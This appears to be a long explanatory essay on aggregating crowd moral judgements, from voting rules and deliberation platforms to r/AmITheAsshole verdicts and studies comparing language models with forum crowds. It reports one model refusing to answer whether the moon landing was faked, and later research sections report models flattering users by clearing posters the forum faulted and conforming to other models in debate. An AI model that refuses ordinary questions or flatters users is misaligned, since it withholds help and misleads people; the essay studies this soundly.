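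How votes are combined matters even when everybody agrees on who should vote and on what question. Suppose a hundred people rank three responses to the man who stole a car to reach the hospital: punish him, make him compensate the owner, or excuse him completely.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Punish | Compensate | Excuse |
| 35 | Excuse | Compensate | Punish |
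| 25 | Compensate | Excuse | Punish |

If the response with the most first choices wins, the man is punished. If the responses are compared in pairs, compensation beats punishment by 60 to 40 and excuse by 65 to 35, so he has to compensate the owner. A third common rule eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Under this rule, compensation's 25 votes go to excuse, and the man is excused. The same hundred opinions therefore produce three different outcomes, depending on the voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most familiar voting rules agree when applied to their averaged model, but the proof does not extend to an ordinary set of rankings like this one.

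Verdiesen and colleagues faced a similar choice in a real project, between two voting methods called Schulze and Ranked Pairs. Both elect any option that beats every other in a pairwise vote, but they can rank the options differently. The researchers considered Ranked Pairs more resistant to strategic voting. They chose Schulze because it is easier to understand and more information about it was available, which are reasonable grounds but not ones the participants chose.

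### Deliberating before the vote

Verdiesen and colleagues designed their system, Massive Open Online Deliberation (MOOD), to improve people's judgements before combining them. They distinguish social acceptance, which is a fact about what people support, from moral acceptability, which is an ethical judgement. For example, residents might support a ban on polluting vehicles in a city centre while business owners oppose it, but their views don't determine whether the ban distributes its burdens fairly.

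A MOOD debate has four stages:

1. Someone proposes an open question and has four weeks to gather enough support for a debate.
2. Participants suggest answers and argue for and against them, giving a source for each factual claim.
3. They rank the five most popular answers. They then either fill in a questionnaire about harm, fairness and authority or discuss the values involved.
4. The platform publishes the results for both social acceptance and moral acceptability.

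In July 2017, the city of Rotterdam used the process at a citizens' event, partly face to face, with 616 active participants. Small groups ranked possible answers to a question, discussed the values behind them and ranked the answers again. One group considered how to make educators aware of the skills children need to take part in society. It first preferred more dialogue between schools and parents, but after the discussion preferred drama lessons on social themes with parents taking part. Half of all participants changed their rankings, and the first choice changed on 15 of the 65 issues. Of the 303 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, most said that they understood the others better, including 77 per cent of those who had changed their ranking.

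The changes show that a single vote can miss what people think after a discussion, but not that the later rankings were morally better. No comparison group ranked the answers twice without a discussion, so some people may have changed their minds anyway. Others may have followed a persuasive speaker. In Condorcet's terms, discussion may raise *p* by giving people better reasons, but it also makes their votes less independent. Verdiesen and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

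Deliberation is a good response to the complaint about missing reasons, since participants have to state their reasons and others can reply. It may also help minorities, who can explain what they would lose under a proposal before the majority votes. It does less to address the step from "is" to "ought", because the questionnaire's score for moral acceptability is an average of the participants' own answers and so measures another kind of social acceptance. The researchers say that a high or low score shouldn't decide the matter by itself.

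### Principles written by the public

A crowd can write the rules instead of judging cases. Constitutional AI trains a language model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. Anthropic first trained its Claude models with a list from its own staff, who drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its researchers then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to try a list from the public.

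Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the survey company's tools could not cover. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275, and then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

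score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Here is an invented example in which group A contains 65 per cent of the participants:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

A plain majority vote would rank the first statement higher, but this rule ranks the second higher because its support is more even. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would enter the constitution. With two groups, a statement can't reach that score unless at least 72.3 per cent of each group agrees. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. It does, but a demanding kind that gives a sizeable minority something close to a veto.

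A small minority gets much less protection. If 20 of the 1,002 participants belonged to a persecuted group and all voted against a statement, they would lower agreement in the smaller opinion group by only five or six percentage points. The researchers found two opinion groups because they looked for broad patterns in the votes, so a small group with a distinctive interest is counted within one or the other.

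The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The two models did about equally well on knowledge and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

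This approach meets several objections better than Delphi does. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than crowdworkers' ratings. A critic can object to a particular principle and propose a replacement. The participants also said how a chatbot should behave, whereas Delphi's crowdworkers judged which acts are wrong. The public has a reasonable claim to a say in how a chatbot behaves, even if it is sometimes mistaken about ethics.

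But the researchers made all three of Baum's choices themselves. They decided whom to recruit, wrote 21 statements to start the process, and chose the scoring rule. They stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95, which made the two models easier to compare but had nothing to do with what the public wanted.

It is also unclear how closely a model follows such a list. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of it. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, if the public endorsed both respect for the law and the protection of life, the model would still have to decide the case of the stolen car.

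## 2011 to 2026: what an online crowd's verdict records

Researchers have to reconstruct what the majority thinks from comments and votes on a website, and the website's design affects what they find. Arguments about majority judgement usually assume that the majority's view is already known. A popular source of data is the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole.

### How the forum reaches a verdict

The forum is very large. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, count more than 22 million subscribers, and Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, give a figure of 2.8 million visitors a week. Members reply to a post with comments, which normally include one of five verdicts:

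| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | Not the person who posted |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The person who posted |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone involved |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody |
| INFO | Not enough information | The commenter can't tell yet |

Members also vote on each other's comments, and a comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. About 18 hours after the post appears, a bot labels it with the verdict of the highest-scoring comment. The official label can therefore differ from the most common verdict. If ten NTA comments have 100 points each and one YTA comment has 300, the label is YTA. The winning comment may also owe some of its points to being funny or early.

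Researchers can avoid this by counting the verdicts in the comments. One reason Chen and colleagues give for doing so is that cascades of social influence skew the votes heavily towards the majority or official verdict. But researchers still have to reduce five verdicts to two sides. Russo and colleagues keep only NTA and YTA, while Chen and colleagues drop INFO, then combine YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH. In an invented thread with 40 NTA comments, 35 YTA, 20 ESH and 5 NAH, the first method gives a 53 per cent majority for the poster and the second a 55 per cent majority against.

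How often this happens depends on how common the other verdicts are. Russo and colleagues report that NTA and YTA make up 98.6 per cent of verdicts, which would make such cases rare. But they also report NTA at 63 per cent and YTA at 27 per cent, which add up to 90, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Who judges, and what they hear

Researchers know little about the people making these judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* cites research showing that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, but a forum about weddings and family quarrels may attract a different group from Reddit as a whole. Russo and colleagues found explicit information about age and gender for only some commenters. For the rest, they guessed from where else on Reddit each person had posted.

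The people who comment are also a small fraction of those who read, and nobody has a record of what the rest thought. Russo and colleagues collected 684,360 direct replies from the second half of 2024, or about 26,000 a week. If the forum had as many visitors then as Chen and colleagues report, there was less than one reply for every hundred unique weekly visitors.

Everyone who does comment relies on one person's account. Members can ask questions, but they can't check the answers. Suppose the man who stole a car to take a woman in labour to hospital tells his story on the forum. He will mention the contractions and the empty street. The car's owner might have mentioned that a neighbour had already offered them a lift.

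This weakens two of Surowiecki's conditions, diversity and decentralisation. Members still bring their own experience of similar conflicts, but none has independent knowledge of this one, so the whole crowd shares any error caused by what the poster leaves out.

The surplus of NTA verdicts could arise because people describe their own behaviour favourably, or because considerate people are more likely to worry that they did wrong, and so to post. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need both parties' accounts of the same conflicts, with each account judged by different members.

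### Estimates that converge without improving

Members can read other people's verdicts before they give their own. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing others' answers affects a crowd when the correct answer is known. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times.

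For two questions, the students saw the group's average after each round. For another two, they saw everybody's estimates, and for the last two they saw no one else's estimates. The researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing with each other, so the only sensible reason to use other people's estimates was to improve their own.

The estimates converged when students could see them, but the crowd as a whole became hardly any more accurate. The researchers analyse this with an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

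collective error = average individual error − diversity.

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Here is an invented example with four people and a true value of 100:

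| | Estimates | Group average | Individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| After | 102, 104, 106, 108 | 105 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The typical person in this example improved a lot by listening to the others, but the average is exactly as wrong as before. An outsider is worse off, because the estimates used to lie on both sides of the truth and now all lie above it. Lorenz and colleagues found a milder version of this effect, in which they had to widen the range by about one estimate at each end before it contained the true value. The students also became more confident relative to those who did not see others' estimates, although the group had not become more accurate.

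The experiment directly removes independence, which reduces diversity. It also shows that a crowd's accuracy depends heavily on how its guesses are combined. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644 because a few guesses were enormous. The geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less influence, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues could see that the geometric mean worked better because they knew the answers, but nobody can check ways of combining moral judgements against known answers.

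Other researchers have disputed how general the result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls it surprising, since earlier research had found that people's estimates improved when they received statistics or arguments from the rest of their group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed, together with how much a few people dominate the network. Influence therefore doesn't always make a crowd's estimates worse, but agreement is weaker evidence when people have seen each other's answers.

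### The effect of one random vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied the question on a working website in an experiment published in 2013. The site, which they could not name, collected news stories and resembled Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned each of 101,281 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote as soon as it appeared. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality could not explain differences in later ratings.

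MIT News reports that the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to rate it favourably. These comments ended up with average ratings 25 per cent higher than comments that received no artificial vote, and were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high rating. Down-votes also attracted more down-votes, but they prompted other people to correct them, and the two effects cancelled out. Up-votes attracted more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics or IT.

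Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that an early vote attracted a different set of voters, and concluded that at least part of the early vote's effect came from people changing their opinions. He also describes the ratings as path-dependent, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on the order in which votes arrived.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post or comment and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. The researchers recorded the score four days later and subtracted their own vote.

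| | Effect of one up-vote | Effect of one down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| 93,019 posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| 96,486 comments | No clear increase | −37.4% |

For comments, this is roughly the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found, since here the down-vote had the lasting effect. The effect sizes are uncertain because a few Reddit comments get thousands of points while most get hardly any, which makes averages unstable. Glenski and Weninger's statistical tests also give conflicting results on whether up-votes helped comments. In both experiments, a single arbitrary vote could change where an item ended up, but the results can't be used to predict which way a particular forum will lean.

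These votes undermine both independence and aggregation. A ranking should combine judgements people have already made, but on Reddit it also determines what the next person reads. At the time of Glenski and Weninger's experiment, the site showed only the top 200 comments by default. On r/AmITheAsshole, where the top comment fixes the label, a few early votes could decide between two closely matched comments. Reddit's moderators can hide comment scores for a while, which should reduce the effect. Neither experiment measured how often an early vote changes a moral verdict.

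### Outrage that pays

The web-mining agents did not use votes, but they relied on the emotions people write down being a fair sample of what people feel. In 2021, William Brady and colleagues at Yale University reported a study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users that gave reason to doubt this. People who had received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Experiments on a simulated version of Twitter gave similar results, which suggests that the likes and shares were at least partly a cause.

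In a 2023 study, Brady and colleagues contacted people soon after they tweeted and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage. The readers consistently rated it higher than the writers did.

The first finding means that an act can look worse to a program that counts emotional words simply because condemning it is popular. Dividing each emotion's count by its usual frequency would have improved the 2010 agent's rankings, but it only removes a bias that is the same for every subject. The reward for outrage probably varies by subject, since an audience that applauds anger about tax cheats may ignore anger about noisy neighbours.

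The second finding affects how researchers check such programs. A program that agrees with readers' labels of the emotion in a text will look accurate even when both overestimate what the writer felt. Brady and colleagues studied American users of one platform, so the size of the problem is unknown in Japanese blogs, where Rzepka and Araki did most of their counting. Many of those bloggers presumably had less incentive to write for likes.

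### Telling people how the crowd voted

Lorenz and colleagues studied factual questions, and the voting experiments measured ratings of comments. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of whether knowing the crowd's opinion, without seeing any of its arguments, changes people's moral judgements.

They started with 102,998 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, of which 9,998 had at least 50 usable verdicts. From these they selected 135 dilemmas on 32 topics, with 54,827 verdicts in total. They calculated controversy and group certainty for each dilemma. Controversy is the share of verdicts on the smaller side, from 0 for complete agreement to 0.5 for an even split. Group certainty is the share of comments on each side that sound certain. A language model rated the certainty of each comment on a four-point scale, and only the top rating counted as certain. Its ratings agreed well with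 experts' ratings.

The researchers then recruited 2,159 adults online. Each participant read two of the dilemmas and, for each one, decided whether the poster was at fault and stated how confident they were, also on a four-point scale. What they saw next depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

- The controversy group saw what percentage of the forum agreed with them and what percentage disagreed.
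- The certainty group saw how many people on each side were certain, but not how large the sides were.
- A third group saw both.
- The control group saw nothing about other people, and instead chose a topic label for the dilemma.

The percentages came with a picture of a hundred small human figures, coloured or shaded to match. Participants then gave their verdict and confidence again. Chen and colleagues call a judgement weakened if the person changed the verdict or became less confident, and strengthened if the person kept the verdict and became more confident. They measured strengthening only among the 1,924 judgements that had not started at maximum confidence.

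| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened, where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

A bare percentage therefore tripled the rate at which judgements weakened. Most people's judgements did not weaken, though, and the 15.9 per cent includes people who kept their verdict but became less sure of it. The researchers deliberately chose many divided cases. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the smaller side had at least 30 per cent of the verdicts, so the rates may differ for a typical post.

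People changed their judgements mostly when they found themselves outnumbered. In the controversy group, 27.3 per cent of minority judgements weakened, compared with 7.9 per cent of majority judgements. In the statistical model, each extra ten percentage points of disagreement raised the odds of weakening by more than half. This comparison is less secure than the one between groups, because participants were not randomly assigned to the minority. Someone who reaches an unusual verdict may have been closer to changing it anyway, although the model adjusts for the confidence people reported at the start.

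In the group that saw only how certain each side was, judgements weakened 18.5 per cent of the time when the other side was more certain and 5.3 per cent of the time when it was not. When people could also see the size of each side, the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect of its own, but judgements still weakened less when those who agreed with them were more certain.

Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help a minority resist pressure from the majority, but their most direct comparison supports this only slightly. In the group that saw both signals, 18.1 per cent of minority judgements weakened when their own side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3 per cent when it was less certain, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confident allies seem mainly to have reassured people who were already in the majority. Their judgements showed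 a clear difference, with 4.0 per cent weakening in the first case and 11.7 per cent in the second.

One participant explained that they became less certain because the audience had split almost evenly, while another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." It is reasonable to become less certain on learning that many sensible people disagree. But the participants had learned nothing new about the dilemma itself, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the revised judgements were any better.

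The experiment's participants had committed to a verdict before they saw the crowd's. Forum members may read twenty comments before forming any view, so the crowd could well influence them more. Some of the 54,827 verdicts that Chen and colleagues treated as the crowd's opinion probably already reflect the pressure they were measuring. Where a post shows 95 per cent agreement, those members might have reached the same conclusion separately, or a smaller majority might have grown as later members read the earlier comments.

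### When 55 per cent and 95 per cent become the same verdict

Russo and colleagues note that earlier researchers usually reduced each thread to a single label, taken from the most up-voted comment or from the majority. This discards the consensus level, the share of the crowd that agrees with its own majority. A post that divides the forum 55 to 45 and one that divides it 95 to 5 can both become "NTA". When Russo and colleagues sorted their dilemmas into five bands of consensus, from 50–60 per cent up to 90–100, the bands were almost equal in size, so roughly two-fifths of the dilemmas had a consensus below 70 per cent.

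A label from a close vote is also an unreliable guide to the whole crowd's majority view. Suppose researchers draw a few judges at random from a large crowd and use their majority vote as the label. The table shows how often that label would contradict the whole crowd's verdict, even if the judges never influenced each other.

| Judges | Wrong label if the crowd is 55–45 | Wrong label if the crowd is 95–5 |
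|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 21 | 32% | Almost never |
| 51 | 24% | Almost never |
| 401 | 2% | Almost never |

On a question that divides people 55 to 45, a three-person vote like the ones used to rate Delphi's answers picks the majority view only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Training and testing a program on such labels gives these close splits the same weight as near-unanimous verdicts. The older web-mining agents handled such questions better, because their two-thirds rule would have classed a 55 to 45 split as ambiguous.

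A majority label also doesn't show how sure each side was. In a sample display from the 2026 experiment, 52 per cent of the forum clears the poster and 48 per cent finds the poster at fault. But only 65 per cent of those who clear the poster are certain, compared with 88 per cent of those who find fault. Counting only the people who are certain reverses the verdict, with about 42 per cent of the forum against the poster and 34 per cent in favour. It isn't obvious that confident people should count for more, but the label alone lacks the information needed to consider the question.

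The size of the minority would also matter to the person who asked. A man who asks whether he should apologise to his brother, and gets "NTA" from 95 per cent of the forum, can reasonably decide not to. If the figure is 55 per cent, nearly half the strangers took his brother's side even though they were reading his own version of the quarrel, which is a fairly good reason to apologise.

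## 2023 to 2026: language models measured against forum crowds

People can now ask a chatbot, instead of a forum, who was wrong in a quarrel. Companies train general-purpose language models on much of the web, including r/AmITheAsshole, so the models absorb that forum's moral opinions without a special moral dataset like Delphi's. As a result, since about 2023 researchers have mostly used crowds to test finished models, comparing the models' verdicts with people's, rather than to supply an agent's judgements, as Rzepka and Araki did.

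A model's training text may already contain the answers, so Russo and colleagues took several precautions. They collected 22,451 dilemmas that people posted between July and December 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they tested. A model then retold each dilemma without the forum's slang and format. If it still identified the retelling as a forum post in any of three attempts, the researchers discarded the dilemma. Only 7.2 per cent remained, which left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each. One drawback is that the remaining posts are the ones that least resemble the rest of the forum. Another is that the models judged the retellings, while people had judged the originals.

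### Matching a split instead of a verdict

Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. Russo and colleagues then calculated

gap = |share of people who call the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|.

Suppose 55 per cent of the forum clears the man who quarrelled with his brother. A model that clears him every time agrees with the majority but has a gap of 0.45, while one that clears him in 18 out of 32 answers has a gap of about 0.01.

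The researchers tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The models matched people well when at least 90 per cent of commenters agreed, and much less well when commenters were divided. Two hypothetical programs provide a comparison, one that always gives the majority's verdict and one that tosses a coin. Their figures assume that the dilemmas are spread evenly over consensus levels from 50 to 100 per cent, as the researchers' five bands suggest.

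| | Gap on the most divided dilemmas | Gap on all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority verdict (imaginary) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss (imaginary) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GPT models | about 0.34 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Panel of all the models | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Models with sampled values | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On average, the GPT models do hardly any better than a coin flip. They weren't answering at random, because they did well on the dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, and a coin would do terribly on those. The gap grows on divided dilemmas partly because of how it is measured, since a program that always gave the majority's verdict would show an even steeper rise. The models' mistake was that they often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable", when people were split.

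Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, reduced the gap for every model. Models told to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did no better than the plain GPT models.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that extracts the values, rights and duties mentioned in a text, and grouped the 3,783 expressions it found into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6 per cent of the mentions in the models' rationales and only 35.2 per cent in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 per cent of people's. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the comments on a thread come from thirty-two strangers with different experiences,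 while a model gets the same prompt thirty-two times with a request to be concise.

The researchers' correction, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the prompt from run to run. It starts from how often each value appears in people's rationales and adjusts those frequencies for the topic, such as family or work. For each run, it draws a few values at random in those proportions and tells the model to judge with them in mind. One run might stress honesty and the next harmony, so the verdicts vary too. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Profiles built from Haidt's six broad moral foundations brought no improvement.

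A coin flip would score about the same on those dilemmas, so the drop to 5 points is weaker evidence for the method than the overall drop to 8. However, the researchers took the values from rationales about the same dilemmas they were testing and describe no separate test set, so the method may do less well on new dilemmas.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that retelling a story can change a model's verdict. They had one model rewrite each of 2,939 forum posts from early 2025 in eleven ways while keeping the central conflict the same. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) judged every version, producing about 129,000 verdicts. For a smaller sample of posts, they also kept the stories unchanged and varied only the instructions.

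| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| One added sentence that invites or deflects blame | 10.8% |
| First-person story without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Third-person story | 27.3% |
| Explanation before verdict, instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
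| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Changing trivial details had no detectable effect, since the models were about as inconsistent on unchanged stories. Telling the story in the third person had a large effect, although the facts stayed the same. Some of the gap that Russo and colleagues measured may therefore come from their retellings rather than from disagreement between models and people.

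The effect of the added sentences is harder to judge. In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets very anxious from caffeine asks whether he was wrong to question her request for caffeinated tea. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across the whole set, self-justification slightly increased blame, which is the opposite of flattery. A human reader might react in the same way, since a man who is sure he did nothing wrong is a little different from one who is asking.

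A verdict that depends on where the instructions appear is much harder to defend. Given no instructions, the models mostly offered supportive advice. The share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and about a fifth contained no verdict. The 55 per cent figure needs some caution, because another model had to infer a verdict from each piece of advice, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66.1 per cent of cases. They agreed 88.7 per cent of the time on whether the narrator was at fault at all, so the fall in blame is more reliable. That fall suggests that tests with a fixed list of verdicts overstate how often a model will tell an ordinary user that he is in the wrong.

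Verdicts that blamed nobody were especially unstable. The study gives two figures for how often the rewrites changed them, 30.2 and 54.0 per cent, both well above the 12.4 per cent average for all verdicts. Four models that produce a chain of reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts.

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and there is less evidence about newer ones. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which changed its verdict on 2,300 of 11,265 forum posts. The forum was slightly more divided on those posts than on the rest (average consensus was 84.2 per cent, compared with 88.4) and had faulted the poster twice as often. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers still newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5,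 and looks for a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" in moral judgements.

It is unclear how much steadier people would be, because the fragility study did not ask anyone to judge the rewritten posts. Wording does affect people's judgements. In Bigman and Gray's survey on driverless cars, support for equal treatment fell on half of the questions when the description of that option mentioned killing.

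### When a model clears the person who asks

The supportive advice resembles what researchers call sycophancy, or excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this by testing eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,000 forum posts in which the top comment faulted the poster and 2,000 in which it didn't. On average, the models cleared 42 per cent of the posters whom the forum had faulted, with rates ranging from 18 to 65 per cent across models.

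One of these posters had left his group's bags of rubbish on a tree branch after finding no bins in the park. The top commenter replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o judged him not at fault and called his intention to clean up "commendable".

The forum's ruling looks right in that case, but such rulings are not a very reliable standard in general. Cheng and colleagues took each label from a single comment, which may owe its position to a few early votes. If 45 per cent of commenters would also have cleared the poster, a model that clears him isn't obviously flattering him. The 42 per cent figure also doesn't distinguish flattery from ordinary inaccuracy, because a model that also wrongly condemned just as many blameless posters would be inaccurate without being sycophantic.

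However, the forum ruled against these posters even though they chose what to include in their stories. Rulings against the poster are therefore probably more trustworthy than rulings in the poster's favour, and a model that receives the same favourable account has little reason to be more lenient than the forum.

According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues also presented conflicts from opposing sides, and the models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Two people in a quarrel can both be blameless, but forum members rarely reach that verdict. The test doesn't depend on the forum's ruling, and it gives better evidence of sycophancy than the 42 per cent because the models' answers conflict with each other and not just with one popular comment.

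Cheng and colleagues also measured tone, such as how often a model comforts the user or hedges its advice. Models did both far more often than people. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures penalise tact. It compares the top comments on posts that the forum had faulted with answers from GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Answers with higher sycophancy scores also tended to be more receptive, meaning that they engaged thoughtfully with the other person's view, whether or not they agreed with it.

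To test whether tact raised the sycophancy scores, they had a model rewrite the human comments more receptively. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet their scores rose sharply. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The overall pattern was the same among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. So the forum is a poor guide to telling someone he behaved badly. The criticism doesn't affect the 42 per cent figure, which is based only on verdicts.

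### A bias that people and models share

Agreeing with the crowd can also be a fault. People tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same harm. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. It used answers collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, so the results describe older models.

For one experiment, the researchers invented a new crash scenario, because the models might have learned people's reactions to published ones. A supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lane, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. Half of the 259 Chinese participants read that a person was driving, and half that the vehicle was fully automated. Participants rated blame from 1 to 10, and the researchers asked each model the same questions in 234 separate chats.

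| | Blame for human driver | Blame for automated system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

GPT-4 showed about twice the human difference. But in an experiment with older crash stories, the models tended to rate the driverless car as less responsible than a human driver, while people in an earlier study had rated it as more responsible. The wording may explain this, since the question in the older stories was about the car alone, while the question about blame covered both the automated system and its manufacturer.

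Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher judgement of machines is a prejudice. People could reasonably expect more from a company that has had years to prepare its software than from a driver with half a second to react. But if it is a prejudice, any test that scores a model by its agreement with people will give a higher score to a model that reproduces it.

### Models judging in groups

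Because a single model's verdict may be unreliable, researchers have tried combining several. Russo and colleagues pooled the models' answers, but this helped little, with a gap of 0.22 for the panel and 0.23 for the best single model. Other researchers have let the models discuss the case first.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected the 1,000 most divided posts from 3,272 and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate them. In simultaneous debates, two models gave their verdicts separately, received each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. In sequential debates, they took turns, so the second model already had the first's verdict.

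GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in the two formats. In simultaneous debates, it changed its opening verdict only 3.1 per cent of the time against Claude and 0.6 per cent against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent of debates. In sequential debates where Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately nearly 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, only about 40 per cent of debates ended in the first round.

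The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates inertia, the tendency to repeat one's own verdict, from conformity, the tendency to follow the others. Each time another model had just given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same one were 9.2 times as high, enough to raise a 20 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, where the effect was practically zero. The outcome of a sequential debate can thus depend on which model goes first, an arbitrary choice by the designer.

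GPT-4.1 was therefore easy to sway before it had answered but hard to sway afterwards. If people are at all similar, forum members who read the comments before judging are easier to sway than Chen and colleagues' participants, who gave a verdict before they saw the crowd's.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues compared models' group decisions with the human votes from the Moral Machine. Five models (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model) voted privately on 1,000 driverless-car dilemmas, then discussed any disagreement for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous in 94.7 per cent of cases.

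The researchers measured how far the models were from human preferences by comparing how nine features, such as age and number of lives, affected the models' choices and people's. The average difference rose from 0.209 in the private votes to 0.315 after discussion. The largest change was in choices between humans and animals. In their private votes, the models favoured humans about as strongly as people do, but after discussion they spared humans almost every time. Todorov and colleagues call this norm collapse, because moderate preferences turn into simple rules. Discussion brought the models slightly closer to people on age and gender, where they had disagreed more at the start.

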